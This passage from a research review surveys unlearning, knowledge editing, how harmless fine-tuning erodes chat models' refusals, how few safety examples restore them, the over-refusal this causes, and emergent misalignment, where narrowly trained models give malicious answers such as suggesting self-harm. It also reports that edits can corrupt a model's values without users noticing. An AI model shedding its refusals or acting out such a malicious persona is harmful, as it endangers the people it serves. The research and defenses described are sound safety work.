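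The full method did well at making a model forget a random tenth of CIFAR-100's training images. Accuracy on unseen images was 76.9%, compared with 76.7% for a retrained model and 69% to 73% for three methods that project only the final update. On WMDP, a variant that works on activations lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 28.9% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 57.0%. On TOFU, the usefulness score fell from 1.00 to 0.82, so the method doesn't prevent collateral damage on closely related text.

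### Treating close neighbors separately

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* deals with neighbors directly. As described earlier, its first stage raises the forget loss $L_f$ while holding the loss $L_r$ on less related examples at its original value $L_r^0$. It does this with an augmented Lagrangian, which in its standard form minimizes

$$-L_f+\lambda\,(L_r-L_r^0)+\frac{\mu}{2}(L_r-L_r^0)^2$$

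and regularly adds $\mu(L_r-L_r^0)$ to $\lambda$. If $\mu$ is 10 and the retained loss is 0.05 too high, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5. The weight on retention therefore keeps increasing until the violation disappears, whereas gradient difference leaves it fixed. *SAUL* applies the same technique the other way round, with the constraint on forgetting.

The second stage repairs the close neighbors by training on them, using gradient projection to remove the part of each update that would undo the forgetting. Protecting only the average loss on the forget set would allow some forgotten examples to recover while the loss on others rose, so the method also limits how far the distribution of those losses can move, measured by the Wasserstein distance. In one of the paper's experiments, accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero.

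This order makes sense when a developer can list the neighbors, because the second stage can then use those examples to repair any damage from the first. The paper proves a limit on how much forgetting the second stage can undo, but gives no matching guarantee for new questions about the neighbors. Its tests also use classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the repair would work for facts in a language model.

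### Null-space projection for unlearning

UUE, the unlearning method behind the leakage bound, inserts a small matrix after the feed-forward network in each of several middle layers. Each matrix starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing. For every token in the forget set, the method searches for the activation that would make the original answer more likely, then pushes the model toward the negative of that activation. A projector restricts the push to directions that the retained text hardly uses.

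On TOFU, the developers removed knowledge of two authors from the small model Phi-1.5B. The model's overlap with the answers it was meant to forget dropped from 0.95 to 0.32. A retrained model scored 0.44, so the method overshot slightly. Overlap with the correct answers about other authors stayed near 0.92. On Llama-2-7B, overlap for the other authors fell from 0.98 to 0.91.

The results on hazardous knowledge are much weaker. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.5% to 37.0%, still 12 points above guessing. On MMLU, where the evaluation focused on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. UUE did better than RMU in this comparison, but RMU performed unusually poorly, lowering accuracy on the biology questions only to 40.9%, compared with 31.0% in the ROSU experiments.

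When Wang and colleagues removed the projection, both general usefulness and knowledge of the retained authors fell substantially. Raising the eigenvalue threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score on retained authors from 0.923 to 0.908 and barely improved forgetting. The projection's effect here needn't contradict the findings about AlphaEdit, because the same threshold can remove many directions in one setup and few in another. UUE adds up activations over all the retained tokens, so doubling the amount of similar text doubles every eigenvalue and pushes more directions over the threshold.

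Anyone with the weights can also restore the original model by deleting the inserted matrices. This is convenient for a developer but makes the method unsuitable for removing hazardous knowledge from a model whose weights are public.

### How much data each method needs

| Method | Data behind the constraint | When the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100,000 Wikipedia facts | Once, before editing |
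| BetaEdit | A general set of preserved keys, plus those of all past edits | Before editing, then about every 1,000 edits |
| FisherEdit | 1,000 MMLU questions | Once, before editing |
| GRU | A batch of retained examples | Every step |
| ROSU | A batch of retained examples | Every step, at two sets of weights |
| UUE | Retained examples from the benchmark and Wikipedia text | Once, before unlearning |

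Computing AlphaEdit's projectors took 10.8 hours on a single GPU, while FisherEdit's importance estimates took 18 minutes. Reducing FisherEdit's data from 1,000 questions to 50 lowered its score on neighboring facts only from 75.1% to 74.2%, which may be noise. UUE also worked with a moderately smaller sample of Wikipedia text, but general usefulness and retained knowledge declined when the sample was very small.

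For close neighbors, the choice of facts to protect probably matters more than the number. Each independent key uses up one direction, so in Llama 3 8B's 14,336-input layer a developer could preserve 1,000 chosen keys exactly, eliminating leakage for them, and still have over 13,000 directions for the edit. With 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, no edit can preserve them all exactly. But a rephrased question produces a slightly different key, and the other words in a prompt have their own keys, so the developer would need to include several phrasings of each fact and test on other phrasings. Facts whose keys nearly coincide with the edited one would still force a large update or a weaker edit.

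## How harmless training erodes safety behavior, and how much data protects it

Chat models refuse dangerous requests because developers trained them to, and later training can undo this even when nobody intends it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. A developer who fine-tunes a model to correct a fact or remove some knowledge may therefore also make it more likely to help with crimes. Protecting refusals seems to take far fewer examples than protecting neighboring knowledge. The main drawback of adding these examples is over-refusal, which most studies of small safety sets don't report.

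### How much safety a model can lose

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They trained either all the weights or only low-rank adapters (LoRA). They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, before and after fine-tuning.

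| Model and training | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

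Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made both models comply with most of the harmful requests. It also lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and after 5,000 examples the score was close to chance. Training this harsh damages a model in many ways, so these figures are probably near the worst case for harmless data. With LoRA, refusals persisted after 100 examples. After 5,000, Llama complied with 45% of the harmful requests, although its MMLU score had dropped by only 3 points.

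*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on school mathematics, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after conversation summaries.

### Why refusals are easy to dislodge

Qi and colleagues later proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, so a small shift in the probabilities of those first tokens can change the rest of the answer.

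Guo and colleagues found evidence that models can still refuse after harmless fine-tuning but no longer begin their answers that way. They tested two Llama models that had received extra safety training before harmless fine-tuning eroded their refusals. Forcing every answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

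*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and listed the 50 tokens that the chat version favored most in its answers to harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the pretrained version cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens left it at 35.0%. Suppressing the 50 tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%. Making refusal words more likely is therefore enough to produce refusals, but it is less clear that safety depends on these particular words.

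Harmless fine-tuning seems to override the model's refusal signal without erasing it. Guo and colleagues took the activations at each layer just before the model began its answer and converted them into word scores. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, turning detection into refusal.

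They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance, but a high figure is expected there because the final activation almost completely determines the next word. Copying at earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence and suggests that much of the change is late in the network.

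Some researchers had blamed the loss of safety behavior on a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Training on these examples still raised attack success in three versions of Llama to 53–55% with one method and 62–71% with the other, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Conflict can therefore worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it.

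Another explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. Ji and colleagues argued in 2024 that further fine-tuning therefore tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained behavior. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, so their results provide a weak test of this idea. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama's attack success rate was 59.6% if it had first trained on 10,000 extra safety examples and 85.7% if it had trained on 256. For Qwen, the rates were 67.5% and 72.4%. About forty times as much safety data gave only modest protection, which fits the theory, since even 10,000 examples are few next to a pretraining corpus. But a strong pull toward pretrained behavior should also make refusals hard to restore, and they are easy to restore.

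### How training can turn toward sensitive weights

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.02 between the gradient of a harmless task and the gradient of a set of safety examples. The two gradients were almost at right angles, so judged by gradients alone, harmless training should barely affect safety.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training that starts at right angles to the weight directions safety depends on can still curve into them. Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on $y$, with a loss of $50y^2$. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-xy$. At the start, its slope is −1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so the first step changes only $x$. But the slope for $y$ is $-x$, so once $x$ has grown, training changes $y$ too. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$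 and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. The safety loss is then about $12.5t^4$, so training for twice as long does about 16 times as much damage.

The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The original model already gives exactly the distribution of safe answers that the developer wants. Springer and colleagues adopt this for simplicity and say that weaker conditions are enough.
- Nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions.
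- The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward those directions, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.
- Both losses are smooth, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

If $g$ is the initial fine-tuning gradient and $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

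The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so most of the movement there comes from the second. The safety loss grows with the square of this movement, so it rises by at least roughly $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

The result holds only early in training, and only if the error term in the inequality behind it is small. That term can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved, which is of order $t^3$ and therefore larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The fourth-power law also applies only where $\gamma$ is well above zero. Springer and colleagues say that the curvature calculation needed to check this currently requires too much computation for language models.

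They also conclude that null-space projections give only temporary protection, but the theorem doesn't establish that. In the two-weight example, a rule that blocks every change to $y$ keeps the safety loss at zero forever. Such a rule would fail if the sensitive directions rotated during training, but in the theorem, rotation is only a minor correction. The theorem does show that a favorable angle at the first step doesn't guarantee lasting protection.

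The experiments support one of the assumptions, since a few directions accounted for most of the measured curvature of the safety loss in two small models. Springer and colleagues then scored each fine-tuning run by how much its weight change lay in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that made the models most harmful generally scored higher, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. The score requires the finished weights, so developers can't use it to predict harm before training. The main experiments don't track damage over time, which leaves the fourth-power growth untested.

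Guo and colleagues also measured curvature and found that safety training lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, it rose again in the last layer, by a factor of 11 in one matrix, compared with 1.2 for a science quiz. They regard this sharpening as the cause of the fragility, but it could equally be a symptom. Their estimate uses the gradient of the refusal's log probability. This gradient is small when a refusal is nearly certain and grows when it becomes unlikely, so a model that has stopped refusing would show high curvature whatever made it stop.

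### How many examples prevent the loss

SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' method, adds a small set of harmful requests to fine-tuning. At each step, it applies the gradient projection rule described earlier, treating safety as the old task, and then adds the safety gradient. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the harmful requests.

In the main test, which was deliberately difficult, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from a movie-review task. Without protection, an automated judge flagged 51% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. That share fell to 4.6% with 10 safety examples and 3.5% with 20, then stayed between 3.5% and 3.9% with up to 200. Accuracy on the movie-review task was about 94% throughout.

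The choice of loss mattered more than the number of examples. When Yi and colleagues replaced KL divergence with ordinary supervised training on written refusals, the harmful score was still 31.5% with 10 examples, and supervised training needed at least 100 to match the KL version. They attribute the difference to how much the model learns from each example. A written refusal specifies one correct token at each position, while the original model's predictions specify a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The KL version used almost twice as much GPU memory and time, mainly because the original model has to run as well.

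Twenty examples would probably also be enough for a short run on harmless data, but this experiment didn't test that. With harmless data the gradients hardly conflict, so the projection would have little to remove, and most of the protection would have to come from the KL term. The safety examples and the test requests both come from versions of the BeaverTails collection, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar requests.

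Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, did test harmless fine-tuning, and they used a share instead of a fixed number. Safety data made up 10% of the training mix, ten times the share of web text that protects general ability in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers rarely publish their original safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model produce a substitute:

1. The model writes requests on safety topics and answers them.
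2. Filters remove duplicates, requests that are off topic, and text that is unusually predictable or unusually garbled.
3. A second model flags unsafe answers, and Fang and colleagues replace these with safe ones.
4. The final mix contains equal numbers of replaced and original answers, if there are enough replaced ones.

They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on four safety tests. They also used two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS, at a 10% share.

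| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | AEGIS | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

The same amount of safety data can help or do serious harm, depending on what it contains. Fang and colleagues attribute the BeaverTails results to noisy, low-quality examples. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with public safety data, and replaying that data gave 0.6%, about the same as the synthetic substitute. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, though Mistral lost 9 points on a pronoun test and 4 on medical questions.

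Much of the benefit for Llama came from new safety training rather than from preserving the safety behavior it already had. The average was 6.3% with no safety data and 5.0% when Fang and colleagues dropped the unsafe answers. It fell to 0.6% only when they replaced those answers with safe ones.

More safety data wasn't always better. When Llama was trained on mathematics, raising its share from 10% to 30% increased unsafe answers on one test from 0.9% to 8.1%. The paper suggests that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. The replaced answers may also have run out, since unsafe answers were typically under 10% of the synthetic set. A larger mix would then have contained a smaller proportion of the examples that helped most.

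### How many examples repair it

A developer can also restore refusals after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. On Llama, MMLU scores rose slightly during the repair. The only large side effect was a 10.6-point drop on a reading test in a fully fine-tuned model.

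Zhang and colleagues trained for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. Each cell below gives attack success before fine-tuning, after harmless fine-tuning and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1.5%, 18.5%, 0% | 23.6%, 34.5%, 17.0% | 12.1%, 27.0%, 9.7% |
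| School mathematics | 1.5%, 7.6%, 0% | 23.6%, 29.4%, 16.4% | 12.1%, 14.5%, 9.1% |
| Conversation summaries | 1.5%, 30.9%, 0% | 23.6%, 45.2%, 18.5% | 12.1%, 33.9%, 10.3% |

Performance on the new tasks fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on harmful data. They used 10 examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

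The repair used more data than one example, because an algorithm chose that example from 256 candidates. It checked how well the repaired model matched the safe model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on its task. The kind of example also mattered. On a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, any one of three general refusals reduced the rate to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. Since all three general refusals worked, a developer could probably skip the selection algorithm.

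### Why so few examples can be enough

Examples of refusing some harmful requests can help restore refusal of others, because many requests call for the same behavior. By contrast, a model that has forgotten facts about one virus can't recover them from facts about another. If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest, training needs to restore only the link from recognition to refusal, and any refusal example trains that link equally well.

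Zhang and colleagues found support for this in the gradients. They compared the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal with those from the whole candidate set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, so different refusals change the weights in similar directions. They also emphasize that 20 directions capture 86% to 95% of a safety gradient's squared size. That is weaker evidence, because the gradient from one short example can't have more independent directions in a weight matrix than the example has tokens.

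A shared mechanism also makes refusals easy to overdo. If training on one refusal about computer security can restore refusals about weapons and fraud, it may also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### What protection costs in over-refusal

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how harmless training erodes safety behavior. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each: completing computer code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. During each task they replayed the same 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They included only requests that the original model already handled correctly.

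The study separates two ways of using the replayed examples. Supervised replay trains the model on the written responses. Logit matching instead keeps the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, close to the original model's on the same text. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{responses}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{logits}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each 0 or 1. This gives four combinations, which the table compares after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain harmless requests that sound unsafe, and the last two columns show how many of them the model refused.

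| Model and method | Attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, logit matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
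| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, logit matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points and raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains the hardest harmless requests, by 53.4 points. Logit matching changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. But the original Mistral is a poor reference for safety because it complied with half of the harmful requests. Compared with fine-tuning without replay, logit matching lowered attack success by 23 points and raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 14 points.

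Like a KL penalty, logit matching preserves the original model's faults. Attacks on Mistral still succeeded at a high rate, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the hard harmless requests, whereas fine-tuning without replay had reduced Llama's refusals of those requests to 11%. So part of the apparent loss of safety is a general shift toward answering, which is welcome when the requests are harmless.

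The makeup of the replay set may explain some of the over-refusal. Its harmful examples are plain requests, while its harmless ones are elaborate prompts written to resemble attacks, so a model could learn to refuse any plain request that sounds alarming. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on Mistral, using both losses together and two of the task orders. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, and attack success rose by 5.4 and 1.2 points. Replacing some refusals with harmless examples can therefore reduce over-refusal with a small loss of safety, though the model still refused about half of the hard requests.

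The usual checks on fine-tuning would not have revealed these differences, because scores on the three tasks were similar with all four combinations. Task order also changed the damage considerably. Without replay, Llama's final attack success ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six orders. When science questions were the first task, training on them raised attack success only to 10.4%, but orders that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. A safety test after one edit is therefore a poor guide to safety after the next.

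Measuring a model's activations can't replace testing its behavior either. Earlier research found a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and helps produce refusals. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between this direction before and after training was 0.98 with logit matching, 0.72 with supervised replay and 0.74 without replay. The direction moved about equally far with supervised replay and without replay, but the attack success rate was 1% with supervised replay and 70% without it.

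Restricting weight changes can make a model refuse more harmless requests too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which projects finished weight updates onto directions associated with safety training. At its standard setting, it lowered the attack success rate on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. That setting didn't help on Mistral, although a stricter one brought attack success close to the original level in one run.

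The studies that used 1 to 50 safety examples, and the one that used a 10% share, don't report over-refusal among their main results. Zhang and colleagues' repair barely changed Llama 2's scores on MMLU and a test of open-ended conversation, so that model still answered ordinary questions, but neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 examples. It is therefore unknown whether 20 refusals cause less over-refusal than 500, or whether 20 examples with logit matching would protect a model through three tasks.

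All these experiments also used ordinary or deliberately harmful fine-tuning, not unlearning or factual editing. Unlearning by gradient ascent may disturb refusals more than fine-tuning on 5,000 code examples does. A developer who unlearns hazardous biology also needs the model to refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones, and a general refusal example about computer security can't teach it to tell them apart.

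## Changing one value or refusal policy without changing others

Some edits target a refusal policy. For example, a hospital may want a model that discusses drug doses with doctors but still refuses everything else it refused before. Such an edit can easily change the model's behavior on other topics while barely changing its scores on general exams such as MMLU. Edits meant to improve a model's values can instead have too narrow an effect, changing its behavior only in situations that resemble the training examples.

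### Why a value has no clear boundary

When a developer corrects a fact, such as who someone's mother is, logic determines much of what else should change. But suppose a developer wants a model to give less weight to keeping a promise when breaking it would help more people. Reasonable people would disagree about whether the model should also give less weight to honoring contracts or keeping secrets, and no database lists the right answers. The developer has to decide where the change should stop and then test cases on both sides of that line.

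Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, shows how an edit can look successful when the tests cover only one side. Ji trained 12 small networks to choose between two workshops, one of which a community group had promised to run. The networks always chose the promised workshop, even when the other would help more people. Ji then edited them so that asking which workshop to choose triggered the same computation as asking which one helps more people. In every conflict, the edited networks picked the workshop that would help more people, and they still answered all the factual questions correctly.

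But if the developer wanted the networks to break a promise only when doing so would help at least three more people than keeping it, the edited networks got every large-gap case right and every small-gap case wrong. For example, they would break a promise to four people to help five.

In a second experiment, Ji used a model that scores each option by the number of people it helps, plus a bonus if it keeps a commitment. Training had set the bonus at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji lowered these to 2.5 and 4.5, so that the model should break a promise to help three more people and a pledge to help five more. In cases with a large gap in the number of people helped, the model broke promises 100% of the time and pledges 83% of the time. In small-gap cases, it kept commitments as often as before. The edit could be this precise because the model stores each priority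 as a single number that Ji could find and change. Ji leaves open whether anyone can make such an edit in an ordinary language model.

### Editing single moral judgments

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested whether methods for editing facts also work on moral judgments. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write roughly 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. Each edit changes the word that completes a sentence about an action. For example, one edit makes cheating on an exam illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The new judgments are deliberately odd because models already give the conventional ones.

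They applied five methods to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. Three leave the original weights unchanged: LoRA adds a trained correction to them, SERAC sends relevant questions to a separate model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new judgment.

| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
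| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| SERAC | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| IKE | 100% | 81% | 57% |

ROME's edits depended heavily on wording because ROME attaches the new judgment to the model's internal key for the phrase that describes the action. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam", so a new judgment attached to one phrase often doesn't carry over to the other.

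For each edit, Ripa and Davies also tested ten similar actions that should have kept their original judgment. The usual locality score was identical for every method, so they instead measured how much the probability of a judgment word changed. The average change was at most 0.0027. This is weak evidence that the edits stayed narrow, because a word's probability can triple from 0.1% to 0.3% while changing by only 0.002. They acknowledge that their test of locality is limited.

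*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found much wider effects in newer chat models. The study used 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one, a student discussing a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate their own contribution. A single edit to a model's behavior in one scenario also made it behave more or less ethically in others, depending on the direction of the edit. ROME and fine-tuning generally shifted behavior more than an instruction in the prompt did. Judgments about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, and those about duties were the hardest.

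Part of the shift after harmful edits may come from a general tendency to call actions acceptable, rather than from a change in values. The test sets contain equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that called every action acceptable would score 50% whatever its priorities. But that tendency can't explain improvements after benevolent edits.

Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. After edits with ROME, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8% on yes-or-no questions, and from 85.2% to about 84.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its arithmetic score stayed above 99%, but that is implausibly high for this model, so it is weak evidence that the edits preserved its reasoning. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such edits to corrupt a model's values without users noticing.

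### Narrowing refusals on one topic

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of spread in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They used unlearning to make two chat models refuse less often on one topic, then measured refusals on seven topics. In a second version, they added retained examples of refusals on the other topics, along with ordinary harmless instructions. The table shows the results of reducing safety refusals in Mistral-7B. Every row except the last gives the percentage of prompts the model refused.

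| Test | Original | After narrowing | With retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Harmless requests | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 |

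Refusals on bias and on cybersecurity each fell by 57 points, as much as refusals on the target did. MMLU scores fell by only about one point, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues, when choosing where to stop training, accepted only versions of the model whose scores on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

Reducing refusals on cybersecurity instead caused less collateral damage. In Mistral, refusals fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% on safety, but by only 2 points on bias. One likely reason is that "safety" is a much broader category. Its prompts came from general collections of harmful requests, so the safety edit may not have been very narrow.

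The model's internal representations also fit this pattern. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction that represents safety overlapped with prompts on all the other topics, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with prompts on safety. A developer could measure this overlap before an edit to decide which refusals to protect. But the study narrowed only two topics, too few to show how well the overlap predicts damage.

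The retained refusals fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but recovered only 30% of the loss on bias, and they weakened the intended change by about 4 points. The incomplete repair seems to depend on the unlearning method as well as the data. When Mushtaq and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with retained refusals, Mistral refused 96.0% of the bias prompts and 99.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, while refusals on the target fell to 27.7%. Its MMLU score fell by 3 points. The same combination worked less well on Qwen-7B. That model refused 85% of the bias prompts (originally 100%) and 75% of the cybersecurity prompts (originally 93%), and its MMLU score fell by almost 9 points.

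### Emergent misalignment and five defenses

Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but the term usually means something worse than weaker refusals. A model trained on a narrow task starts behaving badly in many other areas, even when the user asks for nothing harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. Later that year, Woodruff reported a similar effect after training a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Such data seems harmless, and training on it is close to what a developer does when editing a value.

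Researchers have proposed several explanations for emergent misalignment. Narrow training may erode earlier safety training, which would fit the finding that even harmless fine-tuning causes a little emergent misalignment. Narrow training may also strengthen an internal direction that corresponds to a malicious persona. Soligo and colleagues argue that making a model bad in general takes a smaller weight change than making it bad in just one subject, and that the result is more stable. Fine-tuning would then tend to make the model bad in general unless something in the training discourages it.

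Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to discourage it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on about 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four subjects: code, law, medicine or security. The defenses were:

- A KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on the fine-tuning examples close to the original model's.
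- A feature-distance penalty, which does the same for activations at every fifth layer.
- Persona-vector steering. The developer computes the average difference between the model's activations when it plays an evil assistant and when it plays a helpful one, and adds a multiple of this vector to the activations during training. The vector supplies the bad trait, so training has less reason to build it into the weights. The developer removes the vector afterward.
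- Inoculation prompting, which works on the same principle but uses an instruction. During training, the prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant, and the developer leaves this out afterward.
- Interleaving, which mixes in good answers to harmless requests.

The table gives averages over the four subjects for the 7B model. An automated judge rated answers to general questions and to new questions in the trained subject. The share of harmful answers in the trained subject measures how well the model learned the intended behavior, so it corresponds to the success of the edit when a developer makes a legitimate change.

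| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Harmful, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% random good answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected good answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

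The KL penalty and the persona vector prevented nearly all the spread but also considerably weakened the intended change. This is unsurprising for the KL penalty, which acts on the same examples the model is supposed to learn from. A penalty about a third as strong left the intended change almost intact, but 10.7% of general answers were misaligned. A penalty three times as strong nearly eliminated both the misalignment and the intended change. Applying the penalty to separate prompts whose answers should stay the same might avoid this conflict, but Kaczér and colleagues didn't test that.

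Only interleaving prevented most of the spread and left the intended change intact. It also worked on the 32B model, though less completely at a 5% share. Inoculation prompting worked better there than on the smaller model, reducing misaligned answers from 30.3% to 4.5%. But it also reduced harmful answers in the trained subject from 44.4% to 31.7%.

### Choosing the examples to mix in

To select the good answers, Kaczér and colleagues looked for ones that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned model does. They score each candidate by

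$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}.$$

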